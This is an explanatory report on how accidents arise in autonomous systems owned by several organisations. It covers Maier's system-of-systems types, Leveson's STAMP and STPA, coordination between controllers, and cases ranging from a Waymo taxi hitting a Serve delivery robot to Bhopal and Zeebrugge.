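# Accident causation and control structures in multi-owner autonomous systems

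## What are multi-owner autonomous systems and control structures?

On the night of 27 December 2024, a driverless Waymo taxi turned right at a junction in West Hollywood, Los Angeles, and hit a pavement delivery robot owned by another company, Serve Robotics. The robot had reached the kerb, backed up a little and started towards the ramp. Waymo said, according to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), that the taxi's software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object and that the taxi braked hard before hitting it at 4 miles per hour. Neither machine was damaged. Serve confirmed that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot at the time, which was still its practice at junctions. TechCrunch asked both companies about liability if a later collision did more harm, but got no concrete answer.

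A multi-owner autonomous system is a set of interacting machines or software agents that act without step-by-step human command and that more than one organisation owns or operates. Examples include driverless taxis and delivery robots on the same street, the automated weapons of allied armies, and AI agents that buy and sell for different firms. These systems can form without anyone designing them as a whole, as when a taxi and a delivery robot reach the same corner. Researchers studying accidents in these systems try to establish who could have kept the machines' joint behaviour within safe limits, what they knew at the time, and where nobody had the authority to do so.

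### What separate ownership changes

A firm that owns every machine in a system can stop or inspect any of them, test them together, and shut them all down. When several firms own the machines, each has these powers only over its own machines, and nobody has them over the whole system.

Loss of command over parts of a system is familiar from large engineering projects. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998), which engineers still use to classify systems of this kind, gives the example of the International Space Station. The station could not stay in orbit without one particular Russian component, yet the overall development organisation had limited influence over whether the Russian space agency would deliver it on schedule, or at all. Separate ownership also limits inspection, because a firm has no right to read another firm's code or logs unless a contract or a law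 gives it one.

Testing is harder still. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, gives several reasons. The owners change their systems on their own timetables, often nobody has the money or authority to test the combination, and a full test after every change would cost too much. Often the only good way to measure how the whole performs is through simulation or actual operation. This is a safety concern because a combination may not get a real trial until it is first used.

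Separate owners can usually do little more to stop a misbehaving system than Maier describes for the Internet, where they cannot shut down a member but can agree to block its traffic. Vehicle owners on a road cannot do even that. Waymo can halt its own taxi, but a taxi that halts in the middle of a junction becomes an obstacle for everyone else.

### Maier's criteria and the four types

Engineers dealt with divided control long before AI agents, under the name "system of systems". Maier proposed two criteria for such a system. Operational independence means that the components can still do useful work for their own customers when separated from the whole. Managerial independence means that the components actually do operate independently, are acquired separately, and continue to exist on their own. Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, explains managerial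 independence as management by separate organisations under their own policies and rules.

Maier's class does not depend on a system's size, its complexity or the distance between its components. An air defence network with no single command or purchasing authority qualifies even if all of it is on one warship, while a missile does not, however complex, because its motor and sensor are useless apart. Both machines in West Hollywood easily meet the criteria. Maier's class is broader than the subject of this report in one respect, because it does not require the components to be autonomous.

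Maier then distinguished three types by their form of central management, but admitted that the evidence for this further division was much less clear. Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) looked at American defence programmes and found systems that resembled his directed type, except that the components kept their autonomy. These systems became a fourth type, "acknowledged".

| Type | Authority over the whole | Example |
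|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for set purposes; components can work alone but normally obey | Most integrated air defence networks |
| Acknowledged | A manager with objectives and resources for the whole; owners keep their own funding and goals, and changes need agreement | Many US defence programmes |
| Collaborative | Agreed purposes, but no central power to compel | The Internet, whose standards body cannot enforce its standards |
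| Virtual | No central manager and no agreed purpose | The World Wide Web, national economies |

Maier traced many troubled projects to builders mistaking one type of system for another. Builders who take a collaborative system for a directed one have less control than they believe, and they count on cooperation across administrative boundaries that does not reliably happen. The designer of a directed system can, to an extent, require a component to act against its own advantage, but this is unlikely to work in a collaborative system. Safety often depends on such behaviour, because some component has to brake, wait or take a longer route.

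Maier also repeated an older rule of system design, that the greatest dangers lie at the interfaces. He added that when the components are highly independent, the interfaces are the only thing left to design. SEBoK notes that many systems of systems go unrecognised until something makes them significant, and an accident can do that.

### Three tiers of governance for AI agents

A newer scheme covers software agents built on large language models, AI that produces and acts on text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 10 August 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

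Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, as an insurer might in its claims department. It sets each agent's objectives and permissions, controls the network and files through which the agents affect each other, and can change any of this alone. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, such as those of a marketplace. Each governs its own agents but can change the shared rules and infrastructure only together with the others or through the platform's operator. Open environments have no central body. An organisation can restrict what its own agent may do and can contain and verify each interaction with an unknown party, but it depends on voluntary standards and public infrastructure for anything more.

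The two schemes overlap but do not match. Maier mentions "federated system" as another name for collaborative arrangements, and the open tier looks much like his virtual type. But he classifies a whole system by who manages it, whereas Reid and colleagues classify each interaction by what binds the parties to it, so a well-governed marketplace can contain a link to an agent that nobody vouches for. Singular governance has only one owner and serves here as a contrast case. Reid and colleagues argue that even there, failures cannot be broken down into the failures of individual agents, so checking each agent separately will miss some of what the agents do together.

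According to the industry consultations behind the framework, as of mid-2026 designed coordination between agents was rare even within one organisation, and outward-facing agents mostly had narrow tasks and strict limits. However, consumers' own agents were starting to appear as "users" of companies' services. This is in slight tension with the framework's claim that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions, because a company that opens a help desk for people may end up dealing with unknown agents too.

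### The control loop

The rest of the basic vocabulary comes from control engineering, and a car's cruise control illustrates nearly all of it. The driver sets a speed of 100 kilometres an hour. A program, the controller, compares this with the car's speed and sends the engine a command for more or less power. The process being controlled is the car's motion. A sensor counts the turns of the wheels and sends this information to the program as feedback. The program uses the feedback to update its process model, which is a controller's representation of the state of the thing it controls. A person's process model is a belief, while the cruise control's is a speed computed using an assumed wheel size.

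The program responds to this model and has no other information about the road. Suppose a garage fits larger tyres. Each turn of the wheel now carries the car further than the program's calculation allows for, so the computed speed is too low and the program holds the car above 100, even though the sensor, engine and program are all in working order.

The same loop repeats at higher levels. The driver controls the cruise control by setting the speed, watching the speedometer and the traffic, and pressing the brake to cancel. The manufacturer controls the design and the instructions, and learns about the results from complaints, repairs and crash reports. A regulator sets standards for the manufacturer and can order a recall based on the defect reports it receives. A controller is any person, program or organisation that issues commands or rules to keep a process within limits. The control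 structure is the whole arrangement of controllers, commands and feedback, from the machine up to the regulator.

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, draws on a similar hierarchy by Jens Rasmussen and Inge Svedung. Leveson's model, STAMP, treats accidents as failures of control. In Rasmussen and Svedung's diagram, laws, regulations, company policy and work plans pass down the hierarchy, while logs, incident reports and reviews pass up. The upper loops are slow, and a regulator may need years to make a correction, whereas a cruise control makes many each minute.

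The West Hollywood collision involved two such structures. One consisted of the taxi's driving software, Waymo's Fleet Response team (which reviews collision scenes remotely) and, above both, Waymo itself. The other consisted of the robot, its remote supervisor and Serve. TechCrunch describes no channel through which Serve's supervisor could have warned the taxi, or the taxi could have signalled to the robot that it was about to turn. The companies confirmed only one contact between the two structures, a conversation between people after the collision about how to avoid a repeat.

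### Loss, hazard and safety constraint

A loss is an outcome that the people concerned want to avoid, such as death, injury or damage. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions. A taxi that cannot stop before reaching something in its path is in a hazardous state, and any resulting loss depends on the taxi's speed and what is in its path. The collision with a delivery robot at 4 miles an hour caused almost no loss. Engineers focus on hazards because they can control the state of a machine but not who is standing in front of it.

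A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that must hold if a hazard is to be avoided. At the junction, one constraint might be that a vehicle must always be able to stop before hitting anything that enters its path. If a robot may roll off the kerb at any moment, good brakes alone will not enable a taxi to satisfy this constraint. Either taxis must pass kerbs very slowly or robots must stay out of the turning lane until it is clear, and someone has to decide which. Waymo can impose the first rule on its own taxis and Serve can impose the second on its own robots, but neither company can impose a rule on the other.

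### Accidents as chains of faults

Leveson wrote that most accident models explain an accident as a chain of events over time. These events are almost always component faults (a part not doing what its specification requires), human errors or releases of energy. Preventing an accident then means removing an event from the chain, or adding a safeguard so that more things must go wrong together. Leveson granted that such models work well for physical parts that break and for relatively simple systems.

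Fault tree analysis is the most exact form of this view. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed it in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top and works backwards, joining causes by OR where any of them suffices and by AND where all must occur together. For example, a metal press might close only when the operator pushes two buttons, one with each hand. If each button sticks closed with a probability of 0.001, independently of the other, the probability that both stick is one in a million. If spilt coolant can also short both buttons at once, with a probability of one in ten thousand, the OR gate adds this second route and the total rises to about 101 in a million, nearly all of it from the shared cause. The method is good at ranking the contributors, identifying spare parts that add little protection, and giving an authority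 a figure to check. Since 1970 the American rules for airliners have included failure-probability criteria, which brought fault trees into wide use in civil aviation. The analyst needs to know all the parts and how often they fail, so the owners of a multi-owner system would have to pool information that a single manufacturer could supply alone.

The Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason of the University of Manchester set out in 1990, represents an organisation's defences as slices of cheese with holes that shift in size and position. An accident happens when the holes briefly line up and a danger passes through every slice. Some holes are active failures, the unsafe acts directly before the accident. Others are latent failures, which may lie dormant for months. If a hospital pharmacy stores two drugs in similar boxes side by side, the latent failure exists well before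 anyone hands over the wrong box. The model shifted attention from the person who made the last mistake to the people who created the conditions for it, such as those who arranged the pharmacy shelf. It also explains how an organisation with many small defects can go a long time without a disaster. The model is usually presented without arithmetic. Critics object that people apply it too broadly and with too little support from other models.

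With either method, the analyst has to decide how far back to look. Leveson gave the example of the American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to approach via the Rozo radio beacon, which the approach chart marked R, and typed R into the flight computer. In the computer, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson listed seven explanations for how the request led to the turn. These included that the crew skipped its usual cross-check, the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers, the flight computer did not indicate that its first choice was not the nearest beacon, the chart company had not told airlines how its charts and its electronic database differed, and there was no single world standard for such databases. Each of the seven is logically enough to explain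 the sequence, but in Leveson's view prevention requires taking all of them into account. An investigator who stops at one in effect also chooses which organisation will have to change.

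## How can an accident happen when no component has failed?

An investigator who traces an accident back through a chain of events, looking for a broken part or a person's mistake, may find that no part broke. This happened at a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into the condenser that removed the heat. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all its settings unchanged and sound an alarm. One day a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, and the computer followed this rule when the catalyst was already in the reactor but the cooling water had only just begun to increase. The flow of water stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the air.

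Leveson takes the case from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz and points out that every component, including the software, worked as specified. More reliable components would not have prevented the release.

The components can also belong to different owners. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, describe the day when rental cars stopped the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental firm had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as every car on a ferry does. The cars stayed on board until enough tow trucks arrived, although the device, the cars and the ferries had all worked as their makers intended.

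### Safety and reliability

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, distinguishes reliability from safety, two properties that engineers often treat as one. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Engineers can test a component's reliability on a bench. Safety is the absence of losses, and it depends on what surrounds the component. The anti-theft device, for example, is harmless in a car park. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in so short a distance. The two properties can conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it does, because the pressure inside is higher.

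Leveson therefore calls safety an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts interact and can't be found by examining each part alone. STAMP accordingly defines an accident as the result of controls not enforcing a safety constraint, whether the trouble began with a broken part, an outside disturbance or an interaction between working parts. Component faults still matter in the model, but an analyst who finds one also has to explain why design, manufacture or maintenance let the part fail, and why its failure was enough to cause a loss.

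### Causes around the loop

Leveson classifies the causes of accidents by where they occur in the control loop, and she uses the same categories for a valve and a government agency. When the controller is a person or an organisation, the analyst must also explain the circumstances and pressures behind the controller's decisions.

The constraint itself may be missing or wrong. The software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the landing legs signalled a touchdown. The sensors normally also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this, and the engines stopped while the craft was still 40 metres up. Constraints can also contradict each other. For example, the doors of an automated train must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but they must also open anywhere in an emergency.

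Leveson claims that nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Her strongest evidence is a study by Lutz of 387 software errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially hazardous errors arose mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. The study is good evidence of where dangerous errors originate, but it covers only errors caught in testing on two spacecraft, so it cannot establish how often such errors lead to accidents.

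A controller may have the right constraint and still follow a decision rule that breaks it. The rule may be wrong from the start, or the process may change while the rule stays the same. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket reused Ariane 4's inertial reference software but flew a different trajectory, and the rocket was lost on its first flight. Jacques Leplat, a researcher on occupational accidents, called this asynchronous evolution. Owners who update their machines on separate schedules are especially exposed to it.

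In Leveson's view, accidents of this kind most often come from a process model that does not match the process. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches sensing weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the software would not deploy the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground but must not open in flight. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The power pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment. The software's process model had the aircraft still in flight, and the crew's had the reversers deployed. Each response would have been appropriate if the model behind it had been correct.

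A correct command may also never take effect. One of the airliners whose batteries malfunctioned in 2013 had a system that moved valves to carry smoke away through ducts. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves did not move. Leveson finds the same flaw in organisations when safety engineers identify the necessary constraints but do not communicate them to the designers and testers.

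The last group of causes concerns feedback, which can be absent, late or false. Leveson cites the basic principle that a control system can perform no better than its measuring channel. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, but not those of the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so the pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to. Filtering a wheel-speed signal to remove noise can make it arrive late. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators thought a display showed the position of a valve, but it was wired to show only the electrical power to the valve.

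When several controllers act on one process, their commands may also conflict or leave gaps, even if each loop is sound by itself.

### STPA on a brake command

STPA applies this reasoning before an accident. Leveson and Thomas teach it using the example of an airliner's automatic wheel brakes, but its four steps also apply to a driverless taxi about to turn at a corner where delivery robots cross.

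The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis. The losses to prevent might be injury to people and damage to the taxi or to objects outside it. One hazard is that the taxi does not keep a safe distance from people, vehicles and other obstacles, and the matching safety constraint is that it must keep that distance. A hazard should describe the state of the whole system, so "brake failure" is one possible cause of the hazard rather than a hazard itself. The analyst also draws a boundary around the system, and Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts over which the designers have some control. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the wind and the nearby city lie outside the boundary. For the taxi company, another firm's robot also lies outside, but unlike the wind, it has an owner who could change its behaviour.

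The second step is to model the control structure. For the taxi, the model might run from the company at the top, through its remote staff and the driving software, to the brakes at the bottom. The analyst assigns each controller its responsibilities and works out what information it needs to meet them. To brake in time for a robot, the software needs the robot's position and movement, the taxi's own speed, and an estimate of how well the tyres grip. Sometimes the analyst can find a flaw from the diagram alone, such as a controller without the feedback it needs, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same machine.

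In the third step, the analyst looks for contexts in which each command would create a hazard. There are four kinds of unsafe control action.

| Kind | Example for "brake" | Resulting constraint on the software |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No braking when a robot rolls into the taxi's path | Brake when an object is entering the path |
| Given | Hard braking on a clear, fast road with a lorry close behind | Do not brake hard without an obstacle when a vehicle is close behind |
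| Given too early, too late or out of order | Braking for the robot begins when the taxi can no longer stop short of it | Begin while there is still room to stop |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | Release before the taxi has stopped, or continued braking that halts it on a level crossing | Brake until the conflict is over, but do not stop on a crossing |

The context is essential because no engineer would build in a command that was always unsafe. It must describe the true state of the road, since what the software registers belongs among the causes. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action provably complete, although the second is broad and includes braking that is too weak, too strong or uneven between the wheels. They list an unsafe control action even when a safeguard exists against it, because the safeguard may not work.

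Two rows of the table can apply at once. If a robot rolls out ahead of the taxi while a lorry follows close behind, braking hard and not braking are both dangerous. No rule about the brake alone will resolve this, so the analyst has to constrain an earlier decision, such as how fast the taxi approaches the corner.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe control action could occur. A list of causes, such as "sensor fault" and "delay", would not show how they combine. Suppose the taxi does not brake because its process model has the robot waiting at the kerb. Leveson and Thomas would consider this scenario incomplete until it also explained why the model was wrong. Perhaps a parked van hid the robot as it began to move, or the software took a short backward movement as a sign that the robot was giving way. In other scenarios, the command is correct but does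 not work, such as when the software brakes in time but the taxi slides on a wet road. The analyst can include attacks by considering how someone might forge or block each signal.

STPA is a worst-case method. Its users can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but its four steps do not produce probabilities. A company that cannot address every scenario will need another way to judge which are likely, such as a fault tree.

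### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

A control structure that works on its first day may not work five years later. Rasmussen (1997) traces this to ordinary pressure on cost and workload. Managers want more output for less money, and overworked staff find quicker ways to do their jobs. A shortcut that causes no harm becomes normal practice, and the next shortcut builds on it. People notice quickly when they exceed a budget or run out of hours, but they may get no sign that they are near the limit of safe operation until they cross it.

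The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The loading ramp did not suit this type of ship, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The first officer was supposed to stay on deck until the bow doors closed, but officers commonly returned to the wheelhouse early to keep to the timetable. That day the ship sailed with its doors open. The people who designed the berth, assigned the ship to the route and kept the timetable had each met a local need. Leveson uses the case to show how separate decisions can lead to an accident that none of the decision-makers can foresee.

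Drift can also give several safeguards a shared cause of failure, just as spilt coolant can short both buttons of a press. When toxic gas escaped from the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the refrigeration, flare tower, gas scrubber, alarms and water curtain were all out of action. Leveson reports that cost cutting and political pressure had led the plant to stop refrigeration, postpone maintenance and reduce its workforce. She argues that something else would have released the gas even if a worker had not left out a metal disc while washing pipes that day.

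Drift also helps explain why investigators so often blame operators. Staff almost never follow written procedures exactly, and production can break down when they do so in protest (working to rule). After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who departed from a rule. Leveson thus finds it unsurprising that investigations attribute 70 to 80 per cent of accidents to operator error.

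In her book, Leveson makes the stronger claim that drift is predictable, and that good design can prevent it or early indicators can reveal it. The cases only partly support this. Bhopal and Zeebrugge come from a list of disasters, which leaves out organisations that cut the same corners without an accident, or noticed and stopped. No one can check what would have happened at Bhopal with the disc in place, either. The two American space shuttle losses are better evidence. Their physical causes differed (a seal on *Challenger* in 1986 and falling foam on *Columbia* in 2003), but Leveson found many of the same organisational weaknesses behind both.

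### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will sooner or later have a serious accident, whatever its managers do. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to work out what is happening. By "normal" Perrow meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent. Adding safety devices may not help, since they introduce new interactions. He concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

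Leveson adopts Perrow's term "system accident" and agrees with much of his diagnosis. Like him, she writes that engineers are building systems too complex for them to manage intellectually, and that duplicating parts can increase risk. In flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft, all the software problems came from the program that managed the duplicate control systems, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

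Leveson does not accept that the accidents are inevitable. In her account they come from interactions that nobody controlled adequately, and engineers can remove or restrict interactions. Engineers also choose much of the complexity. Physical materials used to limit what they could build, but software removed many of those limits, so engineers now have to impose their own. At the English plant, a mechanical interlock could have kept the catalyst valve shut until the water valve was open, without a computer. Leveson also cites high-pressure steam boilers, which exploded often in the early nineteenth century. Their accident rates fell rapidly once engineers understood what happened inside them.

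The two positions overlap, because Leveson accepts that for some systems the surest protection is not to build them. Neither position is easy to test. Perrow did not say when an accident would happen, so a plant that has not had one yet does not refute him. Leveson can identify a missing control in each past accident, but this does not prove that a designer would have identified all of them in advance. Her remedies also assume that someone has authority over the interaction between components. One company owned both valves at the English plant and could fit an interlock between them. If one firm had owned the catalyst supply and another the water, they would have had to agree on the interlock, and Perrow's pessimism is harder to answer then.

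### What a finding of inadequate control must name

Critics can object that STAMP defines control so broadly that no accident could count against its claim that accidents result from inadequate control. Leveson and Thomas count redundancy, maintenance, regulation, culture, insurance, the courts and even self-interest as forms of control, and they write that the model omits no causes. Even if a meteorite hit the taxi, an analyst could report that control was inadequate because nobody had enforced a constraint keeping taxis clear of meteorites.

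This criticism is correct about the general statement "accidents result from inadequate control", which works as a definition and predicts nothing. But "every accident has a chain of causes" is no easier to refute, and investigators have found chains useful. Leveson's hypothesis in 2004 was that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents, and comparative trials can test that. The individual findings must also be testable, which depends on how the analyst writes them.

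Leveson requires an analyst to identify the constraint that the system violated and explain why the controls did not enforce it. She also adopts four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby: a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to find out its state. Together these suggest that a useful finding should name the constraint, the controller in a position to enforce it, the command that controller gave or withheld, and which of the four conditions was not met. The finding should also name a change that would have kept the constraint in force, so that others can check whether the change would have worked.

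"Inadequate control of the reactor" fails this test because it is too vague to check. A better finding is that the computer held the cooling water at a low rate after the catalyst had gone in, because nobody had told its programmers that the reaction needed the water first. Plant records could contradict this, for instance by showing full flow at the time. The finding is also specific enough to reveal a gap in the proposed remedy. Leveson's version of the constraint is that water must be flowing whenever the catalyst starts to flow, so the software must open the water valve first. By her own account, however, some water was already flowing when the computer froze the settings. A program could meet this constraint and still hold the flow too low. The constraint has to specify enough water for the reaction, or forbid the computer to freeze the settings at that stage.

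Hindsight remains a difficulty, since after any accident someone can write the rule that would have prevented it. One safeguard is to judge each controller by the information and authority it had at the time. Another is to complete an STPA before a taxi goes into service, so that the analysis can be proved wrong if an accident follows a path that is not among its scenarios.

When the machines have different owners, the analyst may find that no controller was in a position to enforce the constraint. For the West Hollywood collision, the analyst might find that no rule settled whether a robot could leave the kerb while a taxi was turning, that the two companies or the city could have made one, and that the robot's supervisor could not tell that the taxi was about to turn. A finding that "Waymo and Serve did not coordinate" would be too vague to act on. The public facts are too few to establish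 the more specific finding, but the analyst could check each part of it against the companies' records.

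## What goes wrong when controllers have different owners?

Machines can hurt someone even when all their controllers are competent, because of how responsibilities are divided among them. Leveson, following Leplat, distinguishes boundary areas, where each controller thinks the other is responsible, from overlap areas, where both control the same thing. Suppose two firms' delivery robots share a goods lift. If the lift's door sensor sticks and each firm waits for the other to report it, the sensor is in a boundary area. The lift itself is in an overlap area, since both firms' robots can send it to different floors at the same moment. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. If both firms tell their robots to act whenever in doubt, one of them will always report a stuck sensor, but the robots will also compete for the lift more often.

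Giving a duty to two people does not by itself close a gap at a boundary. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Breakdown of co-ordination* describes a lapse between Melbourne Airport and neighbouring Essendon. Controllers had to coordinate changes of runway and airspace between the two airports, but they had no written procedure, checklist, tool or memory prompt for doing so, which meant that everyone responsible could forget at once. The coordinator in Melbourne's tower and an approach controller both forgot. Two Boeing 737s came within 2.4 and 2.5 nautical miles of another aircraft, both only 800 feet above it, when the rules required either 3 nautical miles or 1,000 feet. Neither controller seems to have thought the job belonged to the other, so the case fits Leplat's definition only loosely.

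Within one firm, a common manager can decide who is responsible for the boundary between two controllers, and can change that decision later. Two firms have to negotiate the responsibility, and neither has much reason to volunteer, since whoever accepts it may also have to take the blame. They must also notice the boundary before they can negotiate, which is difficult when each firm draws only its own control structure.

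### Coordination and communication

Controllers coordinate when they adjust interdependent decisions to each other. Two decisions are interdependent when the safe choice for one controller depends on what the other chooses. For example, a turning taxi and a crossing robot can each proceed safely if the other waits. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Johnson (2017) observes that safety under such conditions results partly from coordination, but that existing methods gave analysts little guidance on how to examine it. He extended both STPA and CAST, the STAMP method for investigating accidents, and tried the extended CAST on a 2003 friendly-fire shootdown by a Patriot missile battery.

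STPA-Coordination adds steps for finding how coordination between controllers could lead to unsafe control actions. Johnson's guidance for these steps consists of four cases of flawed coordination and nine coordination elements, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. At the West Hollywood corner, authority would concern who may decide which machine goes first, and communication whether either machine could signal this to the other. Predictability would concern whether the taxi's software could rely on a robot that had just backed away from the kerb to stay back. Common understanding would be missing if the robot's supervisor treated the backward movement as a manoeuvre while the taxi's software classified it as giving way.

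Communication is only one of the nine elements of coordination, so a good radio link cannot make up for a dispute about authority. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, state that coordination does not equal communication. Air traffic control has examples of each without the other. *Conflicts with Adjacent Sectors*, a reference article for controllers, describes a common kind of conflict in which two controllers agree on a correct solution and the aircraft still come too close. For instance, they agree that an aircraft will cross the boundary at a lower level, but the first controller tells the crew to descend too late for the aircraft to reach that level in time.

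Controllers also routinely coordinate without talking to each other. According to *ATC Unit Coordination*, neighbouring air traffic units can use a procedure called silent transfer to hand over an aircraft without a call between controllers, as long as it meets conditions the units agreed beforehand. People in the trade say that such a transfer happens "without coordination", because they use the word for the call itself. In Johnson's sense, the two controllers are coordinated, because the standing agreement makes each predictable to the other. Drivers who obey a traffic light do something similar.

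Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, applied STPA-Coordination to a five-day course for drone swarm operators at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Students took turns in two roles while operating up to three drones. The mission operator gave the drones tasks and watched the scene, and the vehicle operator managed launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefs.

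The students sometimes misjudged whether a command was an order or a suggestion from an equal, particularly while swapping roles, and tasks started late as a result. Alerts such as "new detection" were useful, but so many arrived during flights with several drones that operators missed some. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when the radio link dropped or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue its task. This uncertainty could make the drones hard to coordinate with even when they behaved as designed. Stensrud and colleagues proposed a display that shows clearly who has authority to command, along with training on changing scenarios. They also found that a single hazard often involved several elements.

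These findings come from a few sessions in one organisation, where an instructor could step in and everyone had learnt from the same syllabus. Stensrud and colleagues say the method is complete in a way ad hoc analysis could not be, but they report no ad hoc analysis of the same sessions for comparison. The confusion over orders and suggestions is still relevant to multi-owner systems. If two students on the same course can mistake each other's authority, machines from two companies whose designers never met will need an explicit way to distinguish a request from a command.

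The method also takes effort. In *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach*, Pennington (2024) applied it to a "loyal wingman", an autonomous aircraft that fights alongside human pilots. The analysis produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which she condensed into 83 design considerations. Pennington and colleagues report that entering a loyal-wingman analysis of this kind into engineering modelling software took 54 hours, and that the later steps needed more creativity and knowledge of the system. That is a modest effort for a military aircraft programme. A warehouse with machines from a dozen suppliers might need a new analysis whenever one supplier changed its software, and it is unclear who would pay for it.

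### How controllers relate to each other

The elements in Johnson's thesis, which Leveson supervised, describe what coordination needs. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) concede that STAMP does not fully define the more complex interactions found in teams. They propose seven dimensions for classifying how any two controllers relate. The classification might look like this for the West Hollywood collision, as far as the public account allows.

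| Dimension | Possible forms | Taxi and delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controller | Human with human, human with machine, machine with machine | Driving software and a human supervisor |
| Hierarchical structure | Supervisory, peer or a mix | Peer |
| Behavioural intent | Cooperative, mixed or adversarial | Mixed: both want to avoid a collision and neither wants to wait |
| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected | No known link |
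| Information exchange | Active messaging, passive observation or none, leaving only prediction | Observation |
| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic or ad hoc | No published rule on who goes first |
| Developmental origin | Co-designed or "meet in field" | Meet in field |

The last dimension, whether the machines were designed together, matters most when they have different owners. Engineers who design two machines together can give them a common message format and test them together. Without that, machines that first meet in the field must rely on their designers' guesses about what other machines will do.

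Kopeikin and colleagues then define nine dynamics, or things that controllers in a team do. Controllers exchange information with others at the same level (lateral coordination), keep their process models consistent (cognitive alignment), and help complete one another's control loops, as when one person watches a gauge while another turns the valve. They may also share authority, hand it over or redistribute it as they work. The remaining dynamics are changes in who supervises whom, who belongs to the team, and who can reach whom.

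In their version of the control structure, a controller's process model has to cover the controller's collaborators, other controllers and the environment as well as the process itself. For example, a taxi's software needs to estimate where the robot is and what the robot's supervisor is likely to do next. Any of these models can be wrong, so a second controller adds new ways for an accident to begin even when it also adds protection.

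Kopeikin and colleagues used the scheme to classify 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, from drone light shows to concepts for airliners with a single pilot. Proposed systems had more complex interactions than systems in service. The team warns that its sample does not represent all systems, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of where designs are heading. If interactions are becoming more complex, the accident record will lag behind, because investigators can only study systems that have flown.

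### Unsafe combinations of commands

In ordinary STPA, the analyst examines one command at a time. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart (Volvo Autonomous Solutions) and Punnekkat (Mälardalen University) claim that this makes it impossible to find accidents that arise from a combination of commands, a cascade of failures or a change of state. They consider STPA suited to static, monolithic systems.

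Baumgart and Punnekkat's own case study suggests that "impossible" is too strong. They analysed a quarry where driverless haulers carry stone between two crushers. A central program, Fleet Control, normally directs the haulers, but a person with a remote control can ask to take over one of them, for example to remove it for repair. If Fleet Control agrees, it sends the hauler a message to start obeying the remote control. Using ordinary STPA on a simplified version of this arrangement, they found 15 unsafe control actions. In one, Fleet Control sends the message by mistake. The hauler would then stop obeying Fleet Control before anyone had picked up the remote control, and could keep moving with no controller. This hazard involves the relation between two controllers, yet the analysts found it by looking at a single message. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to check the diagram for controllers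 that can send conflicting commands. But ordinary STPA lacks a procedure that makes the analyst go through the combinations one by one.

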